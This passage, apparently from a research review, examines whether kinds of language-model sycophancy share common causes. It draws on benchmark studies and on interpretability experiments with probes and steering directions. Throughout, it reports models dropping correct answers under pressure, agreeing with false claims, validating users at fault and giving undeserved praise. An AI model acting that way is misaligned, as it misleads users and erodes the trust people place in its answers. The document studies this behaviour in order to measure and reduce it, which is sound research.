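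Noise weakens these correlations, as it does the correlations between models. Huang and Cai compared maps made with the two verdicts listed in opposite orders and found a typical reliability a little above 0.7 for both kinds of pressure. If what remains of the maps after the correction is about as reliable, accounting for noise would raise the median correlation from 0.32 to roughly 0.44. The two kinds of pressure would then have a moderate common element, but most of the variation would still be specific to one kind.

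The figure is modest for two behaviours so alike. Both maps measure answer capitulation, in which a model abandons an answer it has already given, and they differ only in whether the user names the other verdict. Huang and Cai also tested in-prompt deference, where users state their opinion with no earlier verdict in the conversation. In seven base models, they compared how far the same user sentence moved each item with and without a planted earlier verdict. The typical correlation was 0.04 in one model and 0.75 in another. These models had no assistant training, so the range is weak evidence about chatbots, but it shows that a model can defer on quite different items in two nearly identical tests.

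Even the wording of a challenge matters. As OLMo-3 7B was trained, the average effects of the two opposing opinion sentences rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97 across checkpoints. The average effects of the five bare challenges also moved together, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.98, though "Are you sure?" had barely more effect than the neutral remark. The maps agree much less. Once the unpressured answers are taken into account, the map for one opinion sentence typically removes 57% of the error in predicting the map for the other. The map for one challenge removes only 15% of the error in predicting the map for another, and across the two families the figure is 2%. Maps from single sentences are noisy, which lowers all three figures. Still, a researcher who tests one challenge and one opinion could easily find no overlap, and might find little more with two challenges.

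### Firmness as a shared cause

How firmly a model holds its verdict explains much of the overlap there is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave the same moral accounts to eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked each model for its verdict 21 times before applying any pressure. On some accounts all 21 verdicts agreed, and on others at least four differed from the majority. Across ten of the models, a user's fairly confident opinion moved the verdict 39.7 percentage points more when the initial verdicts were divided than when they were unanimous. A mildly worded objection moved it 36.5 points more.

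Both kinds of pressure therefore mostly affect the same accounts, so low firmness alone would make the two maps correlate. Huang and Cai's correction is meant to remove this effect, but some of the remaining correlation of 0.32 may be due to firmness that their measurements missed.

Firmness does not explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave way to the opinion 17.5 points more often than in the control even on accounts where all 21 of its verdicts had agreed. It also does not explain why models respond so differently to the two kinds of pressure on average. If low firmness were the only cause, a model that is unsure about many accounts should be more open to both, but GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points under the fairly confident opinion and 4.7 under the mild objection, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7.

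The rankings of the ten models confirm this pattern. The models ranked similarly under different strengths of opinion, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and under different strengths of objection, with an average of 0.88. The average correlation between rankings under an opinion and under an objection was −0.01. This is stronger evidence of separation than the comparisons of models in earlier benchmarks, because the accounts, the answer format and the scoring were the same for both kinds of pressure. But the result depends on the format. When the models had to answer yes or no instead of writing a free reply, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how Huang and Zhang combined the two phrasings of the question. Part of the rise occurred because pressure made models say "no" more often, whatever the question meant.

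### The same pressure on a different subject

A model that yields on moral questions may not yield on arithmetic. In another test, Huang and Zhang asked six models to follow two counters through updates and decide whether one ended above a threshold. The fairly confident opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 68 to 75 points, several times as much as on the moral accounts. But it moved GPT-5 mini 60.9 points less on uncertain arithmetic questions than on uncertain moral ones. A model's average across both subjects would depend mainly on the test's mix of questions.

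Arithmetic questions also show what a model does when it changes its answer. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies. Under most of the civil opinions and objections, it showed working in 70% to 91% of replies, and at least 84% of those ended on the correct side, so it was using the user's doubt as a reason to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and under the opinion it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

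A simple count of changed answers does not separate corrections from concessions. Suppose a test finds that prompts which make a model change its answer also make it less flattering. If the changes are corrections, both effects are a sign of careful thinking. If they are concessions, the result suggests that capitulation and flattery are separate. A test of whether the forms vary together therefore needs to record whether each change was a correction or a concession.

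### When the model knows something about the user

Another way to test whether forms of sycophancy vary together is to change the context while keeping the question fixed. If a single disposition underlies several forms, a context that strengthens it should increase all of them.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context and tested two behaviours. "Agreement sycophancy" is a kind of validation in which a user describes a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, and the model's advice does not suggest that the user did anything wrong. "Perspective sycophancy" is closer to opinion conformity. The model explains a policy, such as one on immigration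 or taxes, and the student rates how closely the explanation matches their own politics. The student does not state a view in the question, so the model can only infer it from the earlier conversations.

The table shows how often the advice failed to suggest any fault, and the change in percentage points when the model had either the full conversations or a short memory profile extracted from them.

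| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Memory profiles had much larger effects than full conversations in three of the models, though this may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more validating even when the context was unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user, so at least some of its extra validation had nothing to do with pleasing a particular person.

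Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. Jain and colleagues measured it in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, using full conversations only. Adding the conversations made the explanations match students' politics significantly more closely only when the model could work out what those politics were, and then the ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. But a better grasp of the student's personality did not significantly affect validation.

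A model can validate a user it knows nothing about, but it has to know the user's politics to slant an explanation towards them. This difference would exist even if a single disposition drove both behaviours. The comparison is also weakened because a language model scored the advice while students rated the explanations, and 38 students are too few to rule out small effects. The results are averages, so they cannot show whether the students whose histories made a model more validating were also the ones whose politics it echoed.

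*From Preference Data to Personalization* covers more models and more kinds of claim. Its test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages written for synthetic users, in which the user makes a claim about facts, morals, the user's own qualities, the user's work or the nature of AI. The paper measures inappropriate agreement, which is when a model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

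A profile of some other user made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Extra text alone therefore did not cause the increase. But a long conversation with a different user raised inappropriate agreement slightly, so the model did not always need accurate information about the person it was answering.

The 6.97-point rise combines all five subjects. Personalisation could produce it by making a model slightly more agreeable about everything, or by making it much more agreeable about users' work without changing its answers on facts. Telling which happened would require estimating the effect separately for each subject in each model.

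SycoDrift also illustrates a problem with any correlation across realistic prompts, which is that a single message often combines several tactics. Each message was meant to apply one tactic, such as flattery, emotional pressure or an appeal to authority. When two other language models judged a sample of the messages, both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of them, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%. People who plead also tend to flatter and to insist. Even if separate parts of a model respond to pleading and to flattery, the two responses will therefore occur together, because the same messages contain both cues.

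### Eight ways to tell the same story

Adding one cue at a time avoids much of this problem. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) took the general advice requests, the posts by writers at fault and the doubtful statements from *ELEPHANT*, and presented each in eight versions to nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One version was neutral. Each of the others added a single line in which the user expressed certainty, hedged, asked for reassurance, mentioned that friends agreed, described distress, admitted that some people disagreed, or asked for an independent judgement.

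They measure a model's sensitivity in each situation as the share of version pairs in which one response is sycophantic and the other is not. If a model is sycophantic in three of the eight versions, 15 of the 28 pairs differ, and its score is 0.54. If it is sycophantic in all eight, its score is 0, so the measure distinguishes a model that always flatters from one that flatters on request.

Models that were more sycophantic were often not more sensitive to changes in the prompt. On general advice, many models were sycophantic in most versions and varied little. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, endorsed the user's view in 67% of neutral prompts and had a sensitivity of 0.12. On the doubtful statements, several models had lower initial rates of agreement and varied more. Llama-3.2-3B agreed with 50% of the statements and had a sensitivity of 0.23. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that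 already endorses nearly everything can't endorse much more.

The effects of individual cues are better evidence of whether forms vary together. This table gives the change from the neutral version, in percentage points, for two kinds of response.

| Added line | Agrees with a doubtful statement | Clears a writer at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22 | +15 |
| Describes distress | −1 | +5 |
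| Asks for independent judgement | −20 | −4 |

Asking for reassurance raised both by a large amount, including with other wordings. This is the best sign in these studies of a common response to what the user wants. But "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here" is close to an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions might comply in both tasks without any particular tendency to flatter.

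The other cues affected the two responses unevenly. Distress made models a little more likely to clear a writer who was at fault, but it did not make them agree with doubtful statements, and two reworded versions raised that agreement by only one point. The request for independent judgement was nearly five times as effective on the statements as on the posts. A single disposition could still produce this pattern if distress is more relevant to a moral verdict than to a claim about someone's motives. But a developer who tested the request for independent judgement on the statements alone would greatly overestimate its effect elsewhere.

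*SyPS* uses different texts for the statements and the posts, so it shows which cues move both responses on average but not whether the responses move together on the same situation. A better test would ask the model for a verdict, advice and an assessment of what the user has written about the same situation, and repeat this over hundreds of situations with and without each cue.

### What readers see in a conversation

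Scoring several forms in the same conversation comes closer to that test. Rehani and colleagues did this with 877 human readers in three studies. Their Social Sycophancy Scale has eight statements covering uncritical agreement (such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

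The correlations between the three groups in the first study were given earlier. In the second study, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, and a single factor fitted the ratings clearly worse than three factors. By one standard measure, the general factor behind all eight statements accounted for 70% of the variation in total scores in the first study and 61% in the second.

Much of this common element comes from the researchers' instructions to the chatbots. In the first of the two studies, chatbots told to flatter scored 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and 3.82 for obsequiousness, while those told to challenge the user scored 2.70 and 2.17. These differences would produce a correlation of about 0.50 between the two scores even if the scores were unrelated among chatbots with the same instruction. The observed correlation was 0.61. Removing the effect of the instruction leaves a correlation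 of about 0.22 in this study and 0.27 in the other.

Even the remaining correlation may come from differences between readers. Each study used only a small number of conversations, so many people rated the same one. Suppose two people read the same transcript, and one finds the chatbot irritating and rates it high on both flattery and eagerness, while the other rates it low on both. Their ratings will make flattery and eagerness correlate, even though the chatbot's words were the same.

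The three separate groups might also reflect the readers or the questionnaire. Ratings of two statements about agreement, on whether the chatbot disagreed and whether it questioned assumptions, were more closely related than their common factor could explain, probably because the statements mean similar things. One internal tendency in a model could also produce agreement, compliments and exclamation marks, and readers would still rate them separately because they react to each differently. In these studies, people trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited.

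Human readers rated the flattering chatbots only slightly higher for excitement than the challenging ones, 3.93 against 3.51. When Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the scale to all 838 conversations, the ratings were 4.92 and 2.76. The human readers had seen only a few of those conversations, which could partly explain why GPT-4's gap was larger. But GPT-4 may also have recognised when a chatbot was sycophantic and raised all of that chatbot's ratings, which is the risk, noted earlier, of using one judge for several forms of sycophancy.

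## Are agreeing and praising separate processes inside a model?

Readers can't tell from a chatbot's replies whether its agreement and its praise come from the same internal process, because one process could produce both, or two separate processes could often run together. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore looked inside the model. Their paper, released in September 2025 and later revised, is the main evidence that agreement and praise are separate processes.

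### Directions in a model's internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a list of numbers called activations, with thousands of entries in most models. Each layer adds to these numbers and passes the result on, and the model uses the final layer's list to choose the next word.

If a model represents a behaviour consistently, the activations for examples with the behaviour should differ from the rest in a consistent way. The difference-in-means method looks for this by subtracting one average from another:

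w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations of examples with the behaviour, h⁻ for those of examples without it, and w for the activation direction. Suppose a model had only two activations. Two replies with praise have the values (4, 3) and (6, 1), which average (5, 2). Two replies without praise have the values (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The direction for praise is the difference between these averages, (3, 1).

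Researchers can use this direction as a probe. They multiply each activation by the matching entry in w and add the results, so (4, 3) scores 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15. The other reply with praise scores 19, and the two without it score 5 and 9, so any cut-off between 9 and 15 separates the replies with praise from those without. Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some researchers instead take the direction from a classifier trained on labelled examples, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does.

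Steering uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the size of the shift. With α = 2, the average reply without praise moves from (2, 1) to (8, 3), well past the average reply with praise. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction. If these shifts change how much the model praises, the direction affects praise and is not merely correlated with it.

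Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To calculate it, researchers multiply the matching entries, add the results and divide by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), this gives 6 / 10, or 0.6. In a large space, two directions chosen at random are usually nearly perpendicular. With 2,000 activations, their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of 0. Unrelated features of a text would therefore have a low cosine, so a high cosine between the directions for two behaviours needs explaining.

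### True claims, false claims and inserted praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues classify a model's answer by whether it matches the user's claim and whether it is correct.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Differs from the user's claim | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Sycophantic agreement in this sense means deferring to a claim in the prompt on a factual question. A model that repeats a false claim because it doesn't know better is not deferring, so the researchers kept only questions the model had shown it could answer. In the revised version, the correct answer had to be at least about 2.7 times as probable as any alternative when the user made no claim, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*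 (2026) goes on to compare factual and opinion subtypes.

The questions came from nine datasets with nearly 40,000 items in total. They covered simple arithmetic, which country a city is in, Spanish vocabulary, which of two numbers is larger, and general claims. For each item, the researchers varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the reply opened with praise such as "That was such an insightful question".

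They wrote this praise themselves and varied the phrasing so that a probe could not simply detect particular words. For the same reason, they added decoys, such as "You are not exceptional", that resemble praise without being flattering. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so that praise for subtracting 12 from 18 would be undeserved. They then recorded the activations at the end of each completed reply and calculated separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise.

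### The two kinds of agreement come apart

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35 onward. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models from the Qwen, LLaMA and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

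Classification errors in LLaMA-3.3-70B show the split more concretely. In the early layers, a classifier mistook 4,213 of 10,000 cases of sycophantic agreement for genuine agreement, but only 24 for disagreement. At that stage, the model represented little more than the match between the reply and the user's claim. In the late layers, the classifier mistook only 749 for genuine agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then removed one behaviour at a time from the activations by deleting the components along its directions. Probes for sycophantic agreement fell to chance (an AUROC of about 0.44 to 0.55) when the researchers deleted the directions for sycophantic agreement, but kept working when they deleted those for praise. Deleting the directions for genuine agreement weakened these probes only in the early layers.

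The results show that the model distinguishes agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood. The researchers find this surprising because the two kinds of agreement can look the same in the output, so one might expect a single overactive "agreement" feature to produce both. The results do not rule out a single agreement feature.

Suppose a model tracks only two things about a reply, whether it matches the user's claim and whether it is true, and represents each as 1 or −1. Genuine agreement is (1, 1), sycophantic agreement is (1, −1), and the two kinds of disagreement are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Subtracting the average of the other three cases from each kind of agreement gives directions of (1.33, 1.33) for genuine agreement and (1.33, −1.33) for sycophantic agreement. Their cosine is 0, even though both contain the same agreement signal. If the truth signal were 0.07 times as strong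 as the agreement signal, the cosine would be 0.99.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore mean that the model computes whether the reply is true over successive layers, while one agreement signal stays in place. This hypothetical model would also pass the deletion test, because deleting the direction for sycophantic agreement would lower its probe's score to 0.5 and leave genuine agreement easy to detect. The apparently special process for deferring may be ordinary agreement combined with ordinary recognition that something is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to broader properties such as honesty and deception.

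### Steering one behaviour at a time

Two behaviours can have different directions even if the model doesn't use those directions separately, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered each behaviour and measured the effect on all three. In Qwen3-30B, steering changed the targeted behaviour by 16.63 points and the most affected of the other behaviours by 1.02. Steering praise in LLaMA-8B was less selective, with changes of 38.75 and 7.89 points. The effects in Qwen3-30B began around layer 20, where the two agreement directions separate. They persisted after the researchers removed the part of each steering direction that it shared with the other two behaviours.

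The selectivity figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. For praise in LLaMA-8B, dividing 38.75 by 7.89 gives a ratio of about 5. The first version of the paper reported 36.8 for the same model and behaviour because it averaged the ratios from each layer. If steering moves the target by 10 points at each of two layers, and moves another behaviour by 5 points at one layer and 0.1 at the other, the ratios are 2 and 100. Their average is 51, even though the target moved only about four times as much overall.

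For the two kinds of agreement, the controlled test has a more basic weakness. Half of the users' claims were true, and the filter had removed questions the model was unsure about. Without steering, the model therefore agreed with essentially all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims and left agreement with true claims unchanged. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement lowered agreement with true claims and left agreement with false ones near zero.

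A single general push towards or away from agreement would have produced the same results. Pushing towards agreement can't raise genuine agreement that is already at its maximum, and pushing away from it can't lower sycophantic agreement that is already at zero.

The researchers' test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is more informative because it has more room for change. For example, a user might ask what lies beneath Denver Airport and suggest that it's a secret military base. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B agreed across 2,451 prompts.

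| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtract the sycophantic direction | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Add the sycophantic direction | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Subtract the genuine direction | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Add the genuine direction | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Adding the sycophantic direction brought genuine agreement to only 6.3%, although it could rise to at least 9.1%. A single push towards agreement would not easily explain this, but the two-signal model would, because its sycophantic direction pushes towards both agreement and falsehood. These pushes reinforce each other when the user's claim is false and cancel out when it is true. Selective control may therefore be possible even without a dedicated process for deferring.

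Vennemeyer and colleagues report a selectivity of 25.7 for the sycophantic direction on this test, but that figure is high largely because sycophantic agreement started out eight times as common as genuine agreement, so it could fall by more percentage points. In relative terms, subtracting the direction reduced sycophantic agreement by about 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%, a ratio of about three. The model still agreed with false claims on 45.3% of prompts afterward.

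### What the praise direction measures

Praise seems more clearly separate, since its direction has little in common with either kind of agreement at any depth. But the researchers inserted the praise themselves and read the activations after the model had processed the whole reply. The direction could therefore represent the presence of praise in the text rather than what would lead the model to give praise.

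A user's objection can be much easier to detect in a model's activations than whether the model is about to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions, objected to their answers, and recorded the activations just before the models answered again. A direction for whether the conversation contained an objection had an AUROC of 1.000 in both models. A direction for whether the model was about to drop a correct answer reached only 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other on held-out questions.

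These results come from small models and one position in the text, so a larger model might well have a usable direction for capitulation. They do show that probes can easily detect something already in the text. Inserted praise, like the objection, is already in the text, so the near-perfect accuracy of probes for praise is weak evidence about what leads a model to flatter.

Aamir and Bin Adil also show how easily researchers can appear to find a direction that doesn't exist. In a pilot with 52 replies, their capitulation direction scored 0.81 on the replies used to calculate it, but 0.53 on new questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues had thousands of examples and tested on separate ones, so this error is unlikely to explain their results.

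The researchers measured the directions at the end of the reply, which supports the idea that the directions describe finished text. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, directions calculated from arithmetic and from general claims had a cosine of 0.68 at that position. Two tokens earlier, the cosine was −0.12 and the average AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.98 at the end. The researchers argue that the end is the natural place to look because agreement and flattery are properties of a whole response. That is a good reason if the aim is to recognise flattery, but a decision to flatter has to come before the compliment.

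Steering partly answers this objection, because adding the direction makes the model produce more praise. But a direction calculated from French text would probably make a model write more French without explaining why it ever chooses French. Similarly, the praise direction may control the wording of compliments while another part of the model determines when to give them.

The measure of praise has the same gap. Vennemeyer and colleagues made the model complete a sentence that began "you are", usually with a single adjective, and a classifier rated the result as negative, neutral or positive. This shows whether steering turns "you are average" into "you are brilliant", but not whether the model would have commented on the user at all. If making a model more deferential also made it volunteer compliments twice as often, in the same words as before, the average rating would stay the same and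 the test would show no effect on praise.

A follow-up study of praise by Vennemeyer and colleagues suggests that the adjective test covers the less common kind. The study distinguishes praise of the person ("You are brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") and the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). In replies from four recent models, most praise was of the outcome, as was most excessive praise. Models most often overpraised the insight in what a user had written, describing ordinary contributions as unusually nuanced or sophisticated. Telling users that their argument is strong comes close to agreeing with it, unlike telling them they are clever, so outcome praise could have more in common with agreement than the praise inserted in the adjective test did.

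Researchers using another method also found a praise direction without inserting any praise, so praise is more than a product of one research team's templates. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features, or activation directions with a recognisable meaning, from Claude 3 Sonnet without specifying which behaviours to look for. The passage Willison quotes from the paper lists separate features for sycophantic praise, empathy and sarcastic praise. According to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, holding the praise feature at five times its normal level changed the model's behaviour in an exaggerated way. These findings do not show how changing the praise feature affects agreement.

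Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether praise and agreement affect each other in more realistic settings. On TruthfulQA, either adding or subtracting the praise direction left genuine agreement unchanged and raised sycophantic agreement by 0.2 points. However, the replies contained no praise, so the test could not confirm that the praise direction, which was learned from other data, worked on TruthfulQA. On SYCON-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, steering agreement did not change praise. If the model gave no praise in those conversations before steering, subtracting the agreement direction could not have reduced it, even if agreement and praise shared a mechanism. A better test would use conversations in which the model sometimes flatters and sometimes gives way, so that either behaviour could rise or fall.

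The knowledge filter creates a similar problem in the controlled tests because it keeps only questions on which the model is firm. If the model starts with a 1% chance of agreeing with the user and the praise direction raises the log-odds of agreement by 1, the chance rises to only about 2.7%. A moderate effect of praise on agreement would therefore be hard to detect with these questions.

### Separate controls can have a common cause

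Vennemeyer and colleagues' inference from selective steering holds if any shared mechanism would include the steered directions, but it fails if those directions lie downstream of one. Suppose an early part of a model estimates how much the user wants approval, and two later parts use that estimate, one to select the answer and the other to select the compliments. Steering either later part would not affect the other, but in ordinary conversations a user who seemed eager for approval would still get more agreement and more praise.

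The researchers also balanced their data so that praise appeared equally often with true and false claims and with agreement and disagreement. This is good practice for isolating a praise direction, which might otherwise include some agreement. But the balancing removes any natural link between the behaviours, so the data can't be used to measure how often a model combines them on its own. Even if a model gave compliments only when it agreed, the experiment could have found the same perpendicular directions.

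Steering also does not show that a model normally relies on a given direction. When Jain and colleagues added the leading directions for their approval-seeking character to a neutral run of Gemma-2, they reproduced 98% of that character's effect on the model. But removing the corresponding directions from runs with any of the three characters changed the output by less than 7%, so the model could evidently produce the same behaviour in other ways. The characters also relied on largely the same attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, even though probes could tell the characters apart perfectly, so separate directions do not imply separate components.

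Vennemeyer and colleagues used deletions to test whether probes could still detect a behaviour, but they did not remove a direction from the running model to check whether the behaviour stopped. Their later steering test removed shared components only from the steering directions. They steered only three of the five models, leaving out the 70-billion-parameter one. They also studied no base models, so their results can't show whether the separation was there after pretraining or whether one later round of training strengthened agreement and praise together.

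*Sycophancy Is Layered*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the separation between agreeing and praising as in "productive tension" with its own finding that suppressed sycophancy reappears in another form. Both could be true if the two behaviours were separate but came from a common tendency, since blocking one would not stop the tendency from producing the other.

### Why one "sycophancy" direction can still work

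Earlier researchers calculated a single direction for sycophancy in general and used it to steer models successfully. Vennemeyer and colleagues consider the objection that this result supports a single disposition. They reply that a coarse direction can overlap with several separate behaviours and so change them together.

They rely on a theorem about labels that are noisy or mix up different concepts, which Nora Belrose published in 2023 on the blog of EleutherAI, a research organisation. According to the theorem, if any linear predictor, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, predicts the labels better than a constant guess, its weights must have a positive overlap with the difference-in-means direction for those labels. Adding that direction to the activations therefore raises the predictor's output, even if nobody knows which concept the model uses.

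For example, suppose agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), and a researcher labels both "sycophantic". If half the examples show agreement and half show praise, the combined direction is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it both agree and praise more, although the two behaviours share only the label.

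The reply succeeds as a defence, since coarse steering would work whether there was one process or two. But the theorem guarantees only a positive overlap, which can be of any size, so the effect on a particular behaviour could be negligible. The theorem also covers a behaviour only if it helps to predict the labels. If all the labelled examples concern agreement with opinions, nothing guarantees that the resulting direction will affect praise at all. Directions calculated from something other than sycophancy can also work. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with directions for roles such as a sceptic or a judge.

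Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured a drawback of coarse directions in Llama-3-8B. Buchan had users assert opposite positions on the same topic and counted the model as sycophantic if it agreed with both more than 60% of the time. In a casual chat with a "friend", for instance, it agreed that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan calculated one direction from all cases of agreement and disagreement, and used it to push the model towards disagreeing.

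Agreement on the sycophantic topics, which had averaged 93%, fell by 89% of its initial value. Agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, had averaged 96% and fell by 14%. When the user asked neutrally, without the friendly framing, agreement with true statements fell more, from 100% to 70%, even though Buchan used only half the steering strength. A test that used only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering.

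The activations for genuine and sycophantic agreement lay in largely different parts of the model's space, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. The same is true in the two-signal model, where a general direction from disagreement to agreement would be (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.71 to both kinds. However, the sycophantic topics in Buchan's comparison were mostly matters of taste, such as pets, and the others were matters of fact, such as planets, so some of the separation may reflect the difference in topic.

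Equal overlap also doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Buchan suggests that agreement with facts may recover better from the disturbance as the model goes on writing. Alternatively, the distinction between the two kinds of agreement may lie in a few attention heads and get diluted when the model combines their output with everything else. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* fits this second explanation. It studied models that drop correct answers under pressure and found that steering worked well through a small set of attention heads in the middle layers, but not through directions in the combined activations. If the distinction does lie in those heads, steering them should reduce deference while leaving agreement with facts intact. Steering heads at a single layer should fail to separate the two if the difference instead comes from recovery during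 writing.

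## Do factual, opinion and socially motivated agreement share internal machinery?

The experiments that separated agreement from praise treated agreement with false claims as a single behaviour. But a model may give in to a user on a factual question, on a matter of taste, or because the user seems hurt or angry, and different parts of the model could produce the agreement in each case.

### Facts and opinions in two models

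Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem with the brain. If a patient can no longer recognise faces but still reads well, the two abilities may be separate, or recognising faces may be harder and so suffer first from any damage. If a second patient reads badly but recognises faces well, difficulty cannot explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each ability can fail while the other survives, a double dissociation.

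Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn apply this test to language models in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 factual conversations and 3,000 opinion conversations. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, such as that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view and the assistant disagrees or takes a neutral position. The user then objects with one of ten phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study replies. Both types therefore test for answer capitulation, and they differ mainly in whether the question has a correct answer.

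GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. For each type and each model, the researchers kept 500 replies in which the model gave way and 500 in which it held firm. They trained each probe on one type and tested it on both. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

| Model | Tested on | Factual probe | Opinion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual replies | 0.98 | 0.87 |
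| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion replies | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual replies | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion replies | 0.61 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe for either factual or opinion agreement works nearly as well on the other type. In Llama, the factual probe is only a little better than guessing on opinions. The steering directions for the two types are similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but nearly orthogonal in Llama (−0.11).

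Steering Gemma with either the factual or the opinion direction changed the rates of capitulation on both facts and opinions by between 64 and 82 percentage points. In Llama, the opinion direction changed capitulation on opinions by 59 points and on facts by only 11. The factual direction had similar effects on both, 22 points for facts and 19 for opinions, even though it is almost perpendicular to the opinion direction. The two types are therefore more separate in Llama than in Gemma, but a double dissociation would also require the factual direction to affect mainly facts.

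The apparent unity in Gemma may come partly from its wording. Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on the replies' word frequencies alone, and it scored 0.97 on Gemma's factual replies and 0.91 on its opinion replies, almost as high as the probes. Gemma's sample concessions open with formulas such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and the researchers recorded the activations after the reply, so a probe trained on factual replies could also work on opinion replies by detecting an apology. In Llama, the word classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the probes had more room to improve on it.

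A shared direction also does not make the two types equally common. Before the researchers balanced the data, Gemma gave way in 74% of the clear factual cases and 26% of the opinion cases, while Llama gave way in 34% and 44%. Llama's rates are closer together, so comparing rates alone would wrongly suggest that Llama, rather than Gemma, has a single tendency.

The researchers also used the separation in Llama to reduce sycophancy. With one direction calculated from both types, the lowest rates they could reach without spoiling the replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. When they applied the two directions with separate strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Halving the rate for opinions is a real gain, but the combined direction is roughly one mixture of the other two, so a search over many mixtures was very unlikely to do worse.

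If both sets of measurements are right, whether a language model handles facts and opinions with the same machinery varies by model, so each model would need its own test. Two models are too few to show which answer is more common. It's also unclear what decides the answer, because Gemma and Llama differ in size, training data and style of reply.

Behaviour also varies between models. In Aamir and Bin Adil's trivia test, Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 49.7% of cases when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and in 37.7% when the user said the answer was upsetting. For Llama-3.2-1B the order was reversed, with 37.8% for the plain doubt and 52.4% for the emotional appeal. A developer who tested only one of these models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether factual or social pressure changes the other's answers more often.

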